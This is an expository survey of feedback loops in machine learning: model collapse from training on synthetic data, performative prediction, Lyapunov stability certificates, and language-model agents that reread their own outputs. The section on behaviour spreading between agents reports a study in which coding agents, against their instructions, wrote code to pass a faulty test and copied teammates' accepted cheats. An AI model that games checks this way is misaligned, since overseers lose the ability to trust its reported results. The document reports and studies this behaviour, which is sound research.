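They tested the theory on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures of animals and vehicles) and FFHQ (70,000 faces). They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. Every model trained only on synthetic images diverged. A diffusion model called EDM, which generates images by removing noise step by step, stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal amounts of real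 and synthetic data, well beyond the theorem's limit. On FFHQ, it was stable only for λ below 0.5.

An earlier experimental study by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the loop needs new real data in every round, but Bertrand and colleagues' theorem requires only that the original data stay in the training set. In the normal example, however, if the same ten real samples return in every round, the loop settles near their mean and variance, including whatever errors they contain. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews later error bounds, which also require a non-negligible share of real data.

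### Replacing or accumulating data

In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, each round's synthetic data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the data accumulate instead, so that each model trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from several inputs. Each model's predictions, with noise added, join the training data for the next model.

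| Training data in round n | Error relative to the first model | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data, fixed amount | n | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data, n times the first amount | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

The noise that enters in round n makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so it adds 1/n² to the squared error. These terms sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle row shows that with extra data alone, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

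In the normal example, accumulation multiplies the expected variance in round t by 1 − 1/(100t²), so it never falls below 98 per cent of its real value. A similar product appeared earlier, when a controller's correction faded so fast that the state stopped halfway to its target. Here it helps that the changes fade, because the variance would otherwise go to zero. But the loop also never corrects its early errors, so accumulation bounds the error without returning the model to the real distribution.

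Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test loss rose in every set-up when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. For variational autoencoders trained on faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

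Researchers disagree about which rule describes practice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue for accumulation, citing the growth of Meta's training sets from 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that collapse is severe only under strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that accumulation takes in too much synthetic data and produces a worse model than real data alone.

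These claims are compatible, since an error 1.6 times the original is bounded but still worse. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature, and their own requires the error to keep growing. Accumulation seems closer to actual practice, because developers have little reason to delete real data they already hold. However, the Llama figures show that training sets grew, but not how much of the growth was synthetic. A developer with a fixed budget also cannot train on everything, so the result depends on which data the developer keeps.

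### When people choose the outputs

Developers often ask people to choose among a model's outputs and train the next model on the chosen ones. This selection can remove diversity even if every round has unlimited data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates K candidates and a person picks one with probability proportional to its utility to that person, which varies between people. A share α of the next model's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as the original model, and the rest comes from the picks.

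Suppose a model produces two kinds of image, A and B, equally often, and the average utility is 2 for A and 1 for B. If K is very large and α is 0, each round doubles the ratio of A to B. A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and approaches 1. If 10 per cent of the data come from the original model, A's share settles at about 91 per cent.

Without reference data, the limit is also extremely sensitive to people's preferences. If A and B have equal utility, each stays at 50 per cent. If A's utility is 0.1 per cent higher, its share eventually reaches 100 per cent. With 10 per cent reference data, the same advantage raises A's share from 50 to only about 50.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, the loop without reference data converges but is unstable in this sense.

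For finite K, the paper first uses a contraction argument. It measures the distance between two models by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Because each pick depends on K candidates, one round can multiply this distance by at most K(1 − α). That factor is below 1 only if α, the share of reference data, exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is 50 per cent for two candidates and 90 per cent for ten. Whether the loop always converges with less reference data is an open question. It does converge in the example with K = 2 and α = 0.1, where starting shares of 0 and 10 per cent move apart at first, to 5 and 16.7 per cent, but both end at 86 per cent.

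When K is unlimited, this bound is useless, so Zhao and colleagues use the Hilbert projective metric, which compares ratios. In the example, the distance between two models is the difference between the logarithms of their ratios of A to B. Selection doubles both ratios, which leaves the distance unchanged, and the reference data then bring the ratios closer together. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence under several conditions, including a minimum utility above zero. If the reference is the original model and it can produce the highest-utility outputs with positive probability, any α above zero is enough. The analysis is theoretical and assumes that each new model fits its data perfectly, so it excludes the sampling losses that caused collapse in the normal example.

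### Filtering the training set

A program can also do the selecting. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who accumulates real and synthetic images, no longer knows which are real, and can train on only 1,000 per round. They train a small classifier on the original diffusion model's internal representations of real images. Each round, they keep the 1,000 images that the classifier labels most confidently. Images from later rounds tend to receive lower confidence, so the filter keeps more real images than random selection does.

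The filter was compared with six alternatives over five rounds of training on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10. Models trained only on synthetic images collapsed. On digits and faces, the filter gave a lower FID than the other methods with a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, its FID was about the same as that of random selection, and its images were more realistic but less varied, possibly because a filter of this kind also discards unusual real images. The method takes little compute, since the classifier needs training only once and has 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million for the diffusion model.

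The evidence for the filter comes from these experiments, because the theorem offered to explain the classifier's scores is wrong as printed. When the noise variance is 1, the theorem limits the average confidence in the correct class to 0.25, but the best possible classifier for two equally common classes has an average confidence of at least 0.5. The proof incorrectly moves a constant from inside a nonlinear function to outside it. The experiments ran for five rounds, which is too few to show that the loop has a steady state.

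### Image loops as Markov chains

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, treat the feedback loop as a Markov chain whose state is the current image or dataset. If the chain is ergodic, it converges to a single stationary distribution wherever it starts. If the model's internal representations also shrink towards a few directions, the loop ends in what they call neural resonance. The name refers to Alvin Lucier's 1969 piece *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which he repeatedly re-recorded a speech until only the room's resonant tones remained.

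The experiments covered five loops. One repeatedly filters sound through a room's acoustics, and another converts pictures of horses into pictures of zebras and back. The other three use diffusion models. One of these stays fixed and receives features of its own last images, while the other two are retrained from scratch in every round, one with class labels and one without. On handwritten digits, the retrained models' output became repetitive but the digits stayed recognisable. On five classes of ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, the images lost most of their recognisable content within five rounds and turned into textures and patches of colour.

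In two of the diffusion loops, the change per round became small and the total change levelled off, which Vats and colleagues take as a sign of a steady state. The model retrained without labels was still drifting after 100 rounds. A plateau is weak evidence of a steady state, because a slow collapse looks much the same. In the normal example with 10,000 samples per round, the variance falls by only 0.01 per cent each round, yet it still goes to zero. The number the model collapses to in that example depends on its starting point and on chance, so collapse does not require an ergodic chain.

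### Models trained on one another's output

Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, note that few researchers had examined the long-term effects of this. Wei and colleagues extend Bertrand and colleagues' analysis to a network of any size. Each model i trains on its own real data and on a mixture of synthetic data, with a share wᵢⱼ of the mixture coming from model j. Retraining model i amplifies a small error in its synthetic data by at most a factor βᵢ. An equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ is below 1 in absolute value.

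This condition resembles the small-gain theorem in that it can hold only if the product of the entries around every cycle in the network is below 1. Suppose one model has a factor of 1.5 and another has 0.5. If each trains on its own output, the first fails the test. If they train only on each other's output and the factors stay the same, the product is 0.75 and the pair passes. When all the factors are equal, the layout of the network does not affect the eigenvalue test, because each model's shares add up to 1. Wei and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is locally stable if it exists and passes the test, but they do not prove that one exists in general.

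A stable network can still make its models more alike. Suppose two models' real datasets have averages of −1 and 1, and each model trains on equal amounts of its own real data and the other's output. The models' averages settle at −1/3 and 1/3, so the variance between the models is a ninth of that between their real datasets. For networks with symmetric links and models that fit their training mixtures, Wei and colleagues prove that the variance between models is at most 1/(1 + λμ)² times the variance between their real datasets, where μ measures how well connected the network is and equals 2 in this example.

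Wei and colleagues tested four image models on CIFAR-10 in four network layouts. A larger share of synthetic data made the images worse in every layout. When the models had different real data, networks with more links generally lost diversity faster, but the measured diversity of isolated models did not fall with more synthetic data. The researchers attribute this exception to instability, because models that degrade in different ways also become less alike.

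## What is known about language-model agents that read their own earlier outputs?

A language model can also receive its own outputs as input without being retrained. At each step of an agent's operation, the model reads its context, which is the text it is given, and writes more text, some of which goes into the next context. The agent's behaviour can therefore change over time even though the model's weights stay fixed.

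Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this loop with two equations. Without the terms for goals and rewards, they are

u(t) = π(y(t), R(M(t), y(t))),
M(t+1) = W(M(t), y(t), u(t), o(t)).

Here y is the new input, such as a user's message, and R reads the relevant part of the memory M. The model π then produces the action u, the environment responds with o, and W updates the memory. The augmented state consists of the context, the stored memory and whatever the agent acts on.

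The update rule W is a design choice. An appending loop adds each output to a transcript, and a replacing loop keeps only the latest output. Many agents keep a window of recent turns or have the model summarise older ones. Du warns that repeated summaries lose rare details. For example, an instruction never to call the production database directly might survive the first summary but be lost by the third. If each summary keeps such a detail with probability 0.8, it has about an even chance of surviving three. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) points out that the model must write its summary before the context grows so long that the model becomes unreliable.

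### Errors that raise the error rate

Pessimists commonly assume that a model makes errors independently at a constant rate. At 1 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37 per cent, and it falls exponentially as steps are added. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If only 9 tokens in 100 could go wrong, the same error rate would give a 91 per cent chance of success. Their argument combines other researchers' results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on a single task.

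Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the error rate can also rise during a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. By turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result, yet all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

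To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But larger models also lost accuracy when the history contained many errors.

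Sinha and colleagues controlled the history given to the model, which cut the feedback path, and measured how its error rate responded, much as an engineer measures loop gain. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1 per cent with a clean history, plus 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point of errors in its history. The equilibrium rate is then 10 per cent, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the whole history stays in the context, the expected rate approaches equilibrium very slowly, reaching about 4.7 per cent after 100 turns and 6.6 per cent after 10,000, so a test of ordinary length would underestimate the equilibrium rate. If each percentage point of errors in the history added more than one point to the error rate, the rate would keep rising until nearly every answer was wrong.

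Keeping only the most recent turns reduced the effect. The running-sum task doesn't need the older turns, because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word, but other tasks may need them. Asking the models to check their earlier answers worked less well, because the checks used up the context and contained errors of their own.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed each turn's reasoning from the history, so the model started the next turn without it.

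Reasoning protects a model from its old answers, but errors can still feed back within a single turn's reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes how a model writes down a wrong value or assumption, then makes further errors by reusing it. Correcting the original error strongly suppresses the later ones, whereas correcting only a later one usually does not. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds that an error at one reasoning step makes an error at the next more likely.

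Removing old reasoning can also do harm. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b calculate a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls, carrying four exact numbers from call to call. On its main provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 logged runs, including some abandoned development runs, produced no answer. When the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context, its success rate collapsed. Moving the same words into the visible part of the conversation did not help. The state of such a loop therefore includes the words, their position in the context, and how the software labels them.

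These experiments used models from 2025, and current ones probably make fewer errors on such simple tasks. Self-conditioning also appears in more realistic settings, but the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which step was wrong is subjective in these tasks.

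### A counter that nothing corrects

An error can persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to do a small sum, report whether it had seen the record's code before, and write a counter one higher than the last. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's own counter values in the history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it.

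The correct rule for the counter is z' = z + 1, so an error e stays the same at every step (e' = e). This is the earlier example of a loop that is stable but never corrects an error. A long run without errors does not reveal this weakness, because nothing disturbed the counter during the run.

Text can disturb an agent without being false. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter eventually went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model's sums were not detectably worse. An agent's memory system can also help one part of a task while damaging another. Giving the model a list of codes already seen made it better at recognising repeats, but also made the counter go wrong in every run.

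Feedback from the true state, given as a reminder of the correct count before every message, let the model recover from the false value within two steps. In a later experiment with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Replacing the reminder with neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later failed again. The reminder came from a program that had the correct count, and many deployed agents would have no such program.

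### How much the loop keeps

The update rule also determines how long a disturbance lasts. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps and inserted extra text partway through. He converted the text at each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar embeddings into clusters. He counted a run as redirected if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

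The model chooses its words partly at random, so some pairs end in different clusters even when no text is inserted. In appending loops, 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs did so. Inserting up to 400 tokens of text resembling a natural continuation raised the figure to at most 67 per cent, an increase of at most 32 percentage points.

Kaplanski also checked whether runs that left their original cluster after the insertion were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, this happened in 36 per cent of runs with a 400-token insertion. When it kept the full history, this happened in about 50 per cent of runs with a 400-token insertion and 75 to 80 per cent with a 1,500-token insertion. The shorter memory usually dropped the inserted text before the end of the run, but the effect sometimes persisted because the model had written replies while the text was still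 visible.

Loops in which each output replaces the whole state seemed far easier to redirect, but mainly because the inserted text became the entire next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text for one step without writing it into the state, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched clusters. He used gpt-4o-mini for most of the work and replicated some of it with gpt-4.1-nano. Both are small, older models, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones.

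Whether a loop settles also depends on the prompt, even when the model is the same. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a loop with one repeated prompt settled within 20 to 30 iterations, while a loop with a more exploratory prompt showed no sign of settling in 50.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations usually levels off. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. For three small or older open models, it stayed within a band over conversations of around ten turns. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the user's goal lowered its estimated equilibrium divergence from 20.4 to 17.6.

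This is weak evidence of a stable equilibrium. Most of the divergence may be a permanent difference between the two models, which would exist even if neither drifted. Dongre and colleagues also found that the divergence tends to fall after a high value, which they interpreted as a restoring force. Random variation alone would produce the same pattern, since a very high reading is usually followed by a lower one.

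Their theoretical bound on the distance from equilibrium has the form

λᵗ·|D(0) − D\*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ),

where D is the divergence, D\* its equilibrium, λ a number below 1, ε the size of the noise and δ the average strength of the reminders. If δ exceeds ε, the case they use to explain the reminders' success, the bound eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. They call it an interpretive bound and do not claim that it describes all models.

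### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Many agents also read other agents' outputs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with current models in 17 experiments. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, write code designed to pass the faulty test, which is an example of reward hacking (passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws).

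Teams of agents shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Single agents with an empty record also cheated more often when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted (30 of 68) than when not told this (4 of 68).

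One accepted cheat had most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Susceptibility therefore varies greatly between models, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

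Agents copied a cheat almost as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it was presented as a teammate's work (84 of 84). Self-conditioning and the spread of behavior between agents may therefore share a mechanism, since in both cases the model continues from what its context contains.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, and that the record also shows them a working method they might not have found alone. If the second explanation is right, a designer would have to keep rejected code out of the record to cut this feedback path.

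As in Kaplanski's loops, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat was less persistent when less of the history was passed on. When agents that had seen one were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

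Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12 per cent. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the strength of the coupling depends on the task. The networks ran for only five rounds, too few to find out where the spread would stop.

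### What a Lyapunov proof would need

Proving that such a loop is stable requires a measure of the distance between texts. Counting changed words works poorly, because "delete the file" and "do not delete the file" differ by only two words but have opposite effects. Embeddings capture meaning better, but two contexts with nearly the same embedding can still lead to different actions, so the embedding is not a complete state. Embeddings also do not measure correctness. A loop can settle on a false statement, especially if the model treats its earlier actions as evidence that they were right.

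A stability guarantee for the loop also requires a fixed update map. Fixed weights help, but the provider may replace the model, and users and tools keep supplying new inputs. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), which trains a policy to choose what goes into an agent's context, cites the model's randomness as one reason it cannot offer a Lyapunov certificate. Kushner's condition allows for randomness because it requires the Lyapunov function V to fall only on average, but this is hard to prove when the probabilities come from a very large network.

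Finally, the decrease must hold for every context in a region. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. The largest verified controllers described earlier had eight state variables and eight neurons in each hidden layer.

A language model that reads its own outputs must eventually repeat itself if it always chooses the most likely token, has a finite context window and receives no outside input, because the loop then has finitely many states. But this could take up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the repeating text might be useless.

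### Certificates for the structure around the model

One way to avoid these difficulties is to prove a result that holds whatever the model writes. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that configures a company's defences against computer attacks. The agent uses conventional programs to analyse the situation and must choose its action from a finite catalogue. The researchers built a Lyapunov function for the system and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof establishes input-to-state stability, with the attacker's actions as the disturbance, for any controller and any attacker that choose from their catalogues.

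In the running example, suppose a language model chooses the controller's gain at each step from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The loop then multiplies x by 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, so V = |x| falls by at least 30 per cent whatever the model chooses. The proof holds even if the model's memory contains errors or a malicious instruction, so the state doesn't need to include that memory. Adding the destabilising gain of 0.1 from the earlier example to the catalogue would invalidate the proof.

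This proof concerns the structure around the model, and the experiments are consistent with that. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59 per cent lower than with a simple greedy program, and it was identical in all 40 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse defences but used only actions in the method's catalogue. The certificate guarantees stability for both models, so it does not distinguish a good controller from a poor one. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the mathematical model of the network, but not that this model matches a real company's network. The method also requires every action in the catalogue to be safe, and such a catalogue would be hard to write for an agent that produces free text or code.

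*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* controls the model's internal state during generation. Its theorem requires a qualifying starting state, which the software can check from the prompt. The theorem also assumes a property of the model's internal dynamics, which someone must verify for each trained model over the whole operating region. The proof covers the added controller but leaves this property unproved. Du and Chan's bound on the disturbance from a language model is also unproved.

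In *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, Nagaraj (2026) derives the coupling strength above which a group of several agents loses stability, much like the threshold for the two coupled loops discussed earlier. The tests use a simulation in which simple equations stand in for the agents, so the certificate applies to those equations and not to any deployed language model.

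### Forecasting with corrective feedback

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, study language models that forecast a series of numbers, such as electricity use, by feeding each prediction back as input for the next. Near a given trajectory, they approximate the forecast error e by

e' = Ae + ξ,

where A describes how an error carries over to the next prediction and ξ is the new error at each step. In one dimension with A = 1.2, an old error grows like the uncontrolled plant in the running example.

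Their remedy adds an estimate of the current error to the next prediction. If the estimate were exact, the rule would become e' = (A − 1)e + ξ, and an error would shrink to a fifth of its size per step when A = 1.2. More generally, if |A − 1| is at most q < 1, new errors are at most γ, and the estimate is off by at most η, then the forecast error eventually stays within (γ + η)/(1 − q). When A = 0.3, however, the correction would make errors shrink more slowly, to 0.7 of their size per step instead of 0.3.

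The larger problem is that the error must be estimated without the true values, which lie in the future. A small network estimates the current error from earlier differences between the contents of the context and the model's predictions, but once the context contains predicted values, those differences reflect the network's own corrections. The longest forecasts run for 720 steps with a context of 672, so by the end the context contains no real measurements. The bound η is then an assumption about the loop's own behaviour, much like the bound engineers drew from the 25-step test.

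The correction improved forecasts, lowering the mean squared error at 720 steps from 0.417 to 0.395 on one electricity dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues present their theorem as a design principle rather than a guarantee for the full system. They prove it for a linear approximation to the forecasting loop and assume the contraction.

### A proof about the model itself

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, analyses the full network, but in an unusual loop. A model normally picks one token and reads it back. Jones instead feeds back the average of the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the state continuous, so the distance between two states has a clear meaning and calculus applies. Several recent methods for running language models similarly feed back continuous outputs.

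In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the feedback loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the sampling temperature and on a vector that Jones added inside the network. In the chaotic loops, nearby states moved apart exponentially on average over the period measured. Jones gives rigorous guarantees for selected periodic orbits (cycles of states that the loop repeats). These guarantees apply to the transformer itself, but they do not give a region of starting contexts from which an agent would reach its goal.

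The chaotic loops also show how hard it can be to keep the update map fixed. In the smallest model, Jones changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, which changes the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. To predict the text of a chaotic loop, a proof would have to specify the rounding as well as the weights and the prompt.

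## Can a loop be stable and still settle on a wrong answer?

A loop with a valid certificate can still settle at the wrong value, as the controller with the faulty sensor did when it brought its plant to −1.4 instead of 0. For a loop that learns, whether it converges, whether the resulting model is accurate on the data it induces, and whether the outcome is good are separate questions. In Hardt's example, the predicted watch time settles at 5 minutes and visitors then watch for 5 minutes, but only one of those minutes comes from the stable signal. The loop has converged and the prediction is exact, but this does not show that the visitors spent their time well.

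### The stable model and the best one

Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data it induces. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that it induces, but another model might still have a lower performative risk because it would induce different data.

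Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics could describe a lender that predicts borrowers in a stronger group will repay with probability 0.5 + θ, and borrowers in a weaker group with probability 0.5 − θ. The lender offers better terms to people it trusts, so the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

| | Stable model, θ = 1/4 | Optimal model, θ = 1/3 |
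|---|---|---|
| Stronger group, predicted to repay | 75% | 83% |
| Stronger group, actually repay | 75% | 77% |
| Weaker group, predicted to repay | 25% | 17% |
| Weaker group, actually repay | 25% | 23% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its average error is lower because it makes borrowers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. If the lender replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the error rises by 0.007 on the old data, then falls by 0.011 when borrowers respond. People in the weaker group repay less often than before. The model is optimal only in its prediction error, so it can be worse for the people it describes.

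The next retraining would move the optimal model's θ from 0.333 to 0.267, on the way back to 0.25. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes the gap between the optimal and stable models as a property of the problem, not of the algorithm. A better retraining method would therefore reach the stable model sooner but not close the gap.

### How far apart the two can be

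Perdomo and colleagues prove that any stable model is within 2Kε/γ of any optimal one. As in their contraction theorem, ε is the sensitivity of the data and γ the curvature of the loss. K limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the curvature makes the optimal model's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. The two models' data distributions are at most εd apart, so evaluating the optimal model on its own data instead can lower its loss by at most Kεd. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, so this reduction must be at least as large as the gap. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Kεd, so d ≤ 2Kε/γ. In the lending example, ε is 0.2, γ is 2 and K is 1, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083.

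The bound is of little use when K is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the stable model is the worst possible. With one choice of numbers, every data point is z = 0.8θ, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and θ must lie between −10 and 10. On fixed data the best choice is θ = z, so retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 and converges to 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −10 and 10.

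If the loop starts at the optimum, θ = 10, retraining moves it to 8, 6.4 and 5.12, and the risk rises from −30 to −19.2, −12.3 and −7.9. Each retraining lowers the loss on the latest data, but the resulting change in the data raises it by more. |θ| is a valid Lyapunov function for this loop, so the certificate proves convergence to θ = 0, the worst permitted model. Here K is 10 and the bound on the distance is 16, although no permitted model is more than 10 from 0.

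In this example, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2L) and γ/L, where L is the smoothness constant and γ/L is the limit in the contraction theorem. Miller and colleagues prove that below γ/(2L), the performative risk is convex if, roughly, deploying a blend of two models produces data no worse than a mix of the data from each. A convex risk has no false minimum, so a developer can search for the optimum by deploying different models and comparing results. It is faster to estimate how the data respond to deployment and optimise against that estimate, but this is a form of certainty equivalence, so a wrong estimate can lead to a bad model.

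A developer who only retrains may never find out that a better model exists. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it induces. Showing that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would induce. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason.

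### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A loop can also settle on a false belief because a model treats its own output as information about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

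The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is. In the recordings, the expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The first factor in each product is the probability that the expert would open box 1, given where the prize is. The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although it is there only half the time, and it would have done the same for box 2.

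The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing that the sprinkler has been running for ten minutes tells an observer something about the season, but a person learns nothing about the season by turning it on for ten minutes. In the game, the model's choice was random, so it would have been just as likely wherever the prize was. The two factors are therefore equal and cancel, so the probability stays at ½.

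The error requires a hidden common cause, something that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome but that the model cannot observe. In the game, this is the location of the prize. The two calculations agree if the model observes the location before acting, or if no such hidden factor exists. They nearly agree if the model's other observations reveal most of the hidden information.

Certainty would be justified if someone placed the prize in whichever box the player chose. The recordings would look the same, so they don't give the model enough information to select the right calculation. The model also needs information about whether the choice affects the location or the location affects the choice.

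### Why the false belief persists

Ortega and colleagues tested whether disappointing results correct the error when choices are repeated, using a simulated row of five slot machines. The best machine pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That result is three times as likely if another machine is the best, so the odds of machine 3 against any other should fall to a third. But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, so even a loss raises the probability the model assigns to the machine it has just played. A win multiplies the odds by 18.

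Certainty about any of the five machines therefore reinforces itself. In one of Ortega and colleagues' runs, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. Two of the three runs with this error settled mainly on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs settled mainly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the odds calculation explains the pattern.

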